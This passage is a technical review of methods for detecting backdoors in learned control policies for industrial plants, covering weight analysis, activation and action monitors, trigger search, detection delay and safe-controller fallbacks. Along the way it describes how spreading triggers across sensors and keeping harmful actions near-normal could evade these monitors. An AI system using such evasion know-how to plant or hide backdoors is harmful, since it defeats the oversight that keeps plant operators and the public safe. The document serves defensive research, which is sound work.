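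The linear classifier did better in LavaWorld than in Randomized LavaWorld. The LavaWorld trigger is spread over the whole observation, but it also pushes the entries far outside their normal range, so the result does not show that spreading a trigger makes it easier to find.

The last column overstates typical performance because it leaves out the detectors that failed the minimum standard. It also combines detectors that use different methods. Reese and colleagues name the team behind each qualifying detector in these rounds but not the technique, so the figures do not show how well weight analysis alone works on the lidar car. Eight detectors from four teams qualified on the lidar car, and the best had an AUC of 0.999.

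In the analysis of the car, the detectors' accuracy was 95% or 82%, depending on the position of the second block beside the car, which suggests that results can vary within one family of triggers. The detectors were also less accurate on agents that performed best without the trigger. With only 80 models, other differences between the models could partly explain either pattern.

### Trigger size, spare capacity and transfer

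In two TrojAI rounds on malware, the networks read lists of numbers, which are closer to a plant's sensor readings than images are. In the first round, networks of two to seven layers classified PDF files using 135 features, such as page counts. The attackers set between 3 and 30 of the most influential features to values that were either very common or very rare in the data.

Detectors correctly flagged 92% of the backdoored models when the trigger changed fewer than 14 features and 87% when it changed more. The stated margins of error are about one percentage point, but they were calculated as if the results of 120 detectors on the same 60 backdoored models were independent. In a similar round on Android apps, trigger size made almost no difference. The detectors also used a mixture of methods, and the attackers did not weaken the change to each feature when they changed more features.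 The results are therefore weak evidence that spreading a trigger makes a backdoor harder to detect.

A network's spare capacity may affect detection more than the trigger's size does. When a network is much larger than its task requires, training can store a backdoor in many small weight changes that look like ordinary variation. In a network with little spare capacity, the same backdoor has to disturb weights that the main task uses. Huster and colleagues suggest limiting a model's size as a defence, but they did not test this. A buyer could write such a limit into a contract. The lidar car results only partly support the idea that spare capacity hides backdoors. Detectors were less accurate on the deeper networks (84%, compared with 95% on the shallower ones), but they were also less accurate on the narrower ones, which have less capacity.

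A defender who builds a library also has to choose triggers for its backdoored models, and the attacker may use a different kind. Huster and colleagues tested the effect of such a mismatch with 400 small networks that classify pictures of clothing. One trigger was a checkerboard that changed the image only slightly in total, which roughly corresponds to a compact trigger. The other was a watermark that changed each pixel only slightly, which roughly corresponds to a distributed trigger. They trained the classifier on models with one trigger and tested it on models with the other, using different clean models in each group. The table gives the classifier's AUC with sorted weights.

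| Network | Trained on watermark, tested on checkerboard | Trained on checkerboard, tested on watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Five-layer convolutional network | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A classifier trained only on the compact trigger detected the spread-out one almost perfectly. Transfer in the other direction was weaker for the fully connected network, the type most like a policy that reads sensors. Without sorting, the AUC was between 0.45 and 0.63, which indicates poor transfer or none.

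The high score on the watermark is surprising because sorting hides a distributed trigger in the toy plant. Poisoned training must have changed the overall distribution of weights in these networks, not just their arrangement within one unit. We don't know whether it does the same in a controller. The experiment also made transfer easier, since all the models learned the same task from the same data and both triggers worked every time.

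The linear classifier did much worse in TrojAI's second object-detection round, where the test models differed from the training models in both their triggers and their data. Its AUC was 0.52, and none of its seven variants exceeded 0.56, while the best competing detector, a form of trigger inversion, reached 0.93. Because the triggers were not the only change, the result does not show how much of the failure came from them. A defender would face the same uncertainty with a purchased controller, because its training data and trigger may both be unknown.

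### Activations while the policy runs

In the toy plant, the trigger's 100 sensor readings each look ordinary, but together they push the backdoor unit's activation 7 standard deviations above its mean. A range check on the 100 hidden units, set to a 1% overall false-alarm rate, would catch about 99.9% of triggered inputs, compared with 7% for a range check on the sensors and 74% for an energy test.

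The monitor does better here because it reads the output of a unit that training has matched to the trigger. This works only if the policy concentrates its response in a few units, and ABS relies on the same assumption. If the policy divided the signal evenly among 100 hidden units, each would move by 0.7, and a range check on them would again catch only 7%. The policy has to combine the signal before it can change an action, so monitoring a later layer may work better.

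The monitor also has to run while the trigger is present. *UNIDOOR* (2025), which presents a backdoor attack on reinforcement-learning policies, includes two-dimensional plots of policy activations. When the trigger was absent, the activations of backdoored policies looked the same as those of clean policies. Such plots can hide small differences, but they suggest that recording activations during acceptance tests without the trigger would reveal little.

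Vyas and colleagues tested activation monitoring in a version of LavaWorld with a randomly placed wall of lava and three extra lava squares. The trigger is a cross, formed when the extra squares line up with the wall. They trained one clean and one backdoored agent for 60 million frames each, and both were about 95% accurate in 1,000 episodes without the trigger. Many neurons in the backdoored agent responded differently to the cross than to the goal.

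The detector sets a lower and an upper limit for each of 64 neurons, based on their activations in 10,000 clean episodes. It then flags an episode if too many activations fall outside these limits. Limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles gave the 92% detection rate at 3% false alarms mentioned earlier. The paper gives the highest AUC as 0.96 in its introduction and 0.98 in its results.

Vyas and colleagues set the neurons' limits using only clean episodes, so the method does not need examples of the trigger. However, they tried nine pairs of limits with 80 counts each and chose the combination that did best on triggered episodes, which a defender could not do. The choice of limits probably had little effect, since most of the nine pairs gave an AUC above 0.95.

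A bigger gap is the lack of a comparison with the clean agent. If the cross also produces unusual activations there, the detector may be responding to an unusual arrangement of lava. An input monitor might then work just as well, and the activations would not show that the policy has a backdoor.

### From a grid world to a plant

The result comes from one backdoored agent and one trigger pattern, and the task makes detection easier than it would be in a plant. Each square either contains lava or does not, so the trigger appears complete and without noise, and it occupies only a few squares. A trigger distributed across noisy sensors would produce activations that overlap more with normal ones. Another training run might also store the same trigger in different units.

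The counting rule could also fail where a range check on the hidden units would succeed. If the limits are set at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, a typical clean reading would put about four of the toy plant's 100 hidden units outside them, with a standard deviation of about two if the units vary independently. The backdoor unit adds only one to this count, however extreme its activation. The rule is better suited to triggers that moderately disturb many neurons, as the cross apparently does.

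Normal conditions in a plant also change over hours and seasons. Activation limits set during a month of winter operation could cause constant alarms in summer, because new loads and temperatures produce new activations. The grid world varied between episodes, but the clean episodes used to set the limits covered that variation.

*TMT* (2026) presents a backdoor detector for policies that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The detector was trained on trigger-free runs of three tasks and then tested on tasks it had not seen. One part checks whether the network's internal representation of the input resembles those from normal runs. The other predicts how the representation should change from one layer to the next and measures the error. Either part can raise an alarm.

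| Trigger | Triggered runs detected | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| White patch | 100% | 0.57% |
| Physical box | 83.4% | 8.57% |
| The word "carefully" with a red dot | 73.6% | 0% |

Ten other detectors, several adapted from image classification or general anomaly detection, did no better and often worse on the unfamiliar tasks. This suggests that activations can remain useful when normal conditions change, if the monitor accounts for more than each neuron's usual range. But the triggers were visible objects, marks and words, so the experiment did not test small coordinated changes in sensor readings.

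Setting up *TMT* also requires more than clean data, because one of its two parts can't monitor new runs until the backdoor has fired at least once. That part predicts changes between layers, and for the box and the word trigger it covered unfamiliar tasks better than the other part did. *TMT* chooses which pair of layers it should watch by using a run on a familiar task that the detector has flagged and confirmed as a backdoor incident.

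## Judging the controller by its actions

A detector that examines only the controller's actions can measure the trigger's effect but not the trigger. It gives a compact and a distributed backdoor in the toy plant the same score if both produce the same harmful command. How widely the trigger is spread across sensors still matters during testing, because the detector has no harmful action to examine until something sets off the backdoor.

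### Setting off the backdoor by chance

With a threshold of 4.75, the toy plant's backdoor misfires on one clean reading in a million. If the readings are independent, the chance that n of them include at least one misfire is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ

The chance is about 1% for 10,000 readings and 63% for 1,000,000. At ten readings a second, the two tests last 17 minutes and 28 hours. Reaching a 95% chance takes three million readings, or about three and a half days.

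Successive readings in a real plant are not independent, because conditions change slowly. The average number of misfires is unchanged, but they come in clusters with longer gaps between them. If the readout had a correlation of 0.9 from one reading to the next, a million readings would have about a 50% chance of including a misfire. If the readout changed only once a minute, the million readings would contain about 1,700 independent values, and the chance would be 0.17%. The tester also has to notice a misfire that may last a tenth of a second.

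Testing with artificial readings can find this backdoor much faster. Suppose a tester sets each sensor independently to a random value, with every value in its normal range equally likely. The readout's standard deviation rises from 1 to 1.73, and the backdoor fires on about one input in 330, so 1,000 inputs have a 95% chance of setting it off. The same test would never set off a compact backdoor that needs one sensor to read above 4.75. Raising one sensor at a time to 7 standard deviations sets off the compact backdoor but not the distributed one, whose readout moves by only 0.7.

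However, random inputs make harmful actions harder to recognise. The readings contradict each other physically, so there may be no correct action to compare the controller's action with. The legitimate four-sensor heater rule would also fire on about one input in 800.

### Unusual action probabilities

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the probabilities that a policy assigns to its possible actions. Let p_k be the current probability of action k, and let μ_k and σ_k be the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean runs. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the drift score is

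½ × the sum over all actions of ((p_k − μ_k) / σ_k)²

This applies half of an energy test to actions instead of sensors. A controller with 100 sensors may have only a few actions, so the score would add up less noise.

To judge an episode, the method averages the drift scores and calculates the share of steps whose scores were rare in clean runs. It standardises and combines the two results, then flags the episode if the combined score exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs. A separate rule corrects actions during the run. After five consecutive steps with high drift scores, half the time it replaces the policy's action with the most common action at the same step number in clean runs.

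The tests used image patches as triggers in four Atari games, the opponent's moves in three games between simulated robots, and textures in a cooperative team task. The AUC was above 0.90 in every Atari game and between 0.96 and 0.98 in the robot games. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the monitor caught 88% to 92% of triggered robot episodes when it included an extra measure of how abruptly the distribution of drift scores changes, and only about half without it.

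The corrections also restored normal performance. In Breakout, the average score under attack rose from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the original policy without a trigger. This is surprising because the replacement actions do not depend on the current state. They may work in games that unfold similarly each time, but in a plant whose load varies from day to day, the usual command for a given moment could be wrong. According to the paper, the baseline may need recalibration when conditions change.

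*BehaviorGuard* also claims that backdoors shift the action probabilities when no trigger is present. In its plots, backdoored policies have more widely spread drift scores than clean ones in Breakout and more concentrated scores in a robot sumo game. But elsewhere the paper describes backdoored policies as indistinguishable from clean ones on benign inputs, and its reported detection rates for the robot games compare triggered episodes with clean episodes. A defender with only the suspect policy would also have to calculate the baseline from that policy, so the baseline would already include any constant shift.

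The drift score cannot distinguish a harmful action from a legitimate one that is equally rare. Suppose the toy controller normally leaves the heater on, but for one reading in 1,000 it shuts the heater off with near certainty. A shutdown then scores about 1,000, whether the heater rule or the backdoor caused it. A common command given at the wrong moment would score low. *TMT* describes a similar problem with robots, where an attack can consist of plausible movements towards an object that the user did not ask for.

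The paper calls its robot games continuous-action tasks, but the drift score needs a probability for each of a fixed number of actions. Its conclusion leaves continuous-action policies to future work, along with backdoors designed to keep drift low. The paper did not test triggers made of small changes to many sensors.

### Unfamiliar combinations of state and action

A monitor that checks the state as well as the action can detect a common command given at the wrong moment. Guo and Huang's method, PolicyGuard, uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and a measure of its uncertainty, which is low near the examples used to fit the model and higher far from them. The defender records 20,000 clean episodes, and a recurrent network condenses each state, action and preceding history into a short list of numbers. The Gaussian process learns to predict the episode's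 final reward from these numbers, but the monitor uses only the uncertainty.

The model needs a complete episode, which isn't available while the controller is running. Guo and Huang therefore combine the steps so far with endings from recorded clean episodes. They calculate the current step's uncertainty with each ending and average the middle half of the results. Performance was best with more than 64 endings.

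PolicyGuard's average AUC was 0.856 for image-patch triggers in three Atari games and 0.859 for triggers made of opponents' moves in four robot games. On hard-coded backdoors, in which an ordinary if-statement switches to a separate failing policy when the trigger appears, its averages were 0.868 and 0.878, while PolicyCleanse, the reward-based search described earlier, did no better than guessing. Guo and Huang attribute such failures to the absence of a learned backdoor. But PolicyCleanse does not inspect the network, so it more likely failed because an if-statement gives no partial response to guide the search.

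With these results, PolicyGuard would still raise many false alarms in a plant. In two Atari games with the Q-Incept attack, it caught 75% and 80% of triggered steps but also flagged about 10% of clean ones. At ten steps a second, that rate would produce about one false alarm every second. Performance also dropped significantly when random noise in the states exceeded a magnitude of 0.2, especially in the robot games.

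The robot games have continuous actions, with 8 or 17 numbers per step, but the tests did not cover distributed triggers. The triggers were patches of up to 6 × 6 pixels and opponents' moves. In the toy plant, two clean readings are typically 14.1 standard deviations apart, and a triggered reading is typically 15.8 from a clean one. If a model compared raw readings, the triggered state would therefore be only slightly unusual, and detection would depend mostly on the action. Guo and Huang prove that triggered steps have higher expected uncertainty, but the proof assumes that the condensed representations of those steps lie farther from the model's reference points, which might not be true for a distributed trigger.

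They also tested attackers who know about the monitor. In two robot games, the attacker chose harmful actions close to normal ones so that the uncertainty would stay at its clean level. The policy learned this backdoor only when the attacker poisoned more than 40% of the training data, which also lowered its normal performance and raised the uncertainty. This suggests that the monitor is hard to evade, although another attack strategy might do better.

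### Searching for events that make the policy fail

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers before deployment. The method needs a simulator but no access to the network's weights. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method common in game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of moves by an opponent, and a branch scores highly if the suspect policy earns little reward. The search sometimes tries a random new move and otherwise one close to the best so far. It then replays promising sequences to check whether they reliably cause failure.

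The tests used two robot games and a simulated mobile network. In the network, one user's device sends false signal measurements to make the controller disconnect another user. The table shows the share of searches that found a trigger within 1,000 episodes, and it groups the network backdoors by how easily the trigger activates them.

| Task | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
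| Four-legged robots | 59% | 60% | 95% |
| Human-like robots | 3% | 61% | 99.7% |
| Network, highly responsive | 1% | 95% | 94% |
| Network, moderately responsive | 2% | 48% | 91% |
| Network, minimally responsive | 2% | 12% | 74% |

The search found no triggers in clean policies. In the network, less responsive backdoors were harder to find, especially for PolicyCleanse. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their search can also miss rare triggers and suggest repeating it from different random starting points.

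The robot tests involved continuous actions but not small coordinated changes to sensor readings. A search allowed to alter all 100 sensors in the toy plant would probably set off the backdoor, since random values do so once in 330 tries. As with PolicyCleanse, however, strong enough disturbances would also make a clean controller fail.

The Atari version uses a different method that is poorly suited to distributed triggers. It divides each screen into 49 cells, paints over one cell at a time, and keeps the screen only if exactly one cell changes the policy's action. When about 100 of 1,000 screens contained triggers, 15 to 64 screens met this condition for each of four patch patterns. In 70% to 94% of those screens, the method identified the correct cell.

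In the toy plant, the same test would restore one sensor in a triggered reading to its normal value. This would lower the readout only from 7 to 6.93, so the action would almost never change. Restoring a random half of the sensors would lower the readout to 3.5 and stop the backdoor in about 89% of cases. A defender could therefore test groups of sensors, but replacing half the readings might also change a clean controller's action. Both tests require a triggered input, so neither can find a backdoor that remains dormant.

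### How much time an alarm leaves

A monitor of actions cannot raise a correct alarm until the controller has chosen a harmful action. If one action isn't enough to distinguish an attack from noise, the monitor has to wait for more. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) gives a classical limit on this delay, which the statistician Gary Lorden derived. Let γ be the average number of readings between false alarms. Let D be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the readings after the change from those before it, which measures the average evidence in each reading. For large γ, the shortest possible worst-case average delay is approximately

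ln γ / D

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains, for language models, that each reading adds D units of evidence on average and that the monitor can stop once it has ln γ units. For a normally distributed signal that shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. The next table applies the formula to a monitor that receives ten independent readings a second.

| Shift in the monitored signal | Delay with one false alarm an hour | Delay with one false alarm every 28 hours |
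|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 8.4 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 1 standard deviation | 2.1 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.5 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

Halving the shift quadruples the detection delay, so an attacker gains time by making the harmful actions less unusual. Accepting 28 times as many false alarms shortens the delay by only about a quarter. A monitor that does not know what kind of shift to expect will usually take longer.

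*BehaviorGuard* allows at least four suspicious actions before it can intervene. Guo and Huang tested PolicyGuard on only the first four steps after the trigger, because backdoored agents typically needed at least seven harmful steps to fail in Atari and ten in the robot games. An alarm on the fourth step would leave some time to recover in those games, but it would come too late if a single valve command were enough to cause damage.

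Preventing that damage requires a check between the controller and the actuators. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the Simplex architecture as combining an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller and a monitor that switches between them. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the monitor checks the plant's state and the proposed action. A related method, shielding, rejects or modifies individual unsafe actions without replacing the controller.

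The safe controller must take over while the plant is still in that controller's region of attraction, the set of states from which it can recover the plant. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* that the certified part of this region limits how much freedom the untrusted controller can have.

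For example, suppose a safe controller can recover a tank from any level up to 1.70 m, and the backdoor makes the level rise by 1 cm a second. The operator has 20 seconds if the level starts at 1.50 m, but only five if it starts at 1.65 m, the top of the normal range. A detection delay of 2.8 seconds plus three seconds to move a valve comes to 5.8 seconds, which is too long in the second case.

Basing the switch to the safe controller on the plant's state, instead of on evidence of a backdoor, can avoid the detection delay. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes real-time reachability, which calculates the states that the plant could soon enter. The safe controller can take over before any of these states lies outside its region, whatever caused the dangerous action. This requires an accurate plant model and accurate sensor readings, so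 an attacker who falsifies the readings could mislead both the safety check and the policy.

Plan2Cleanse can also act early, but only on triggers similar to those it found before deployment. When an opponent's move resembles one, Plan2Cleanse simulates alternative actions and chooses the best. This raised the human-like robot's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%, compared with 47.0% for a clean policy. Each decision took about 2,000 simulated steps. In the mobile network, where planning is simpler, the average delay was 26 milliseconds.

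*Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) restarts the controller at regular intervals to limit the harm from missed attacks. A restart can remove an intruder's changes to the software, but if the policy itself is backdoored, it reloads the same weights. Periodically handing control to an independent safe controller would at least interrupt the attack.

The right fallback also depends on the system being controlled. *CyFence* (2025) suggests stopping the car for an anti-lock braking system and shutting down more complex systems. Frequent shutdowns may be unacceptable in an industrial plant, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection delay.
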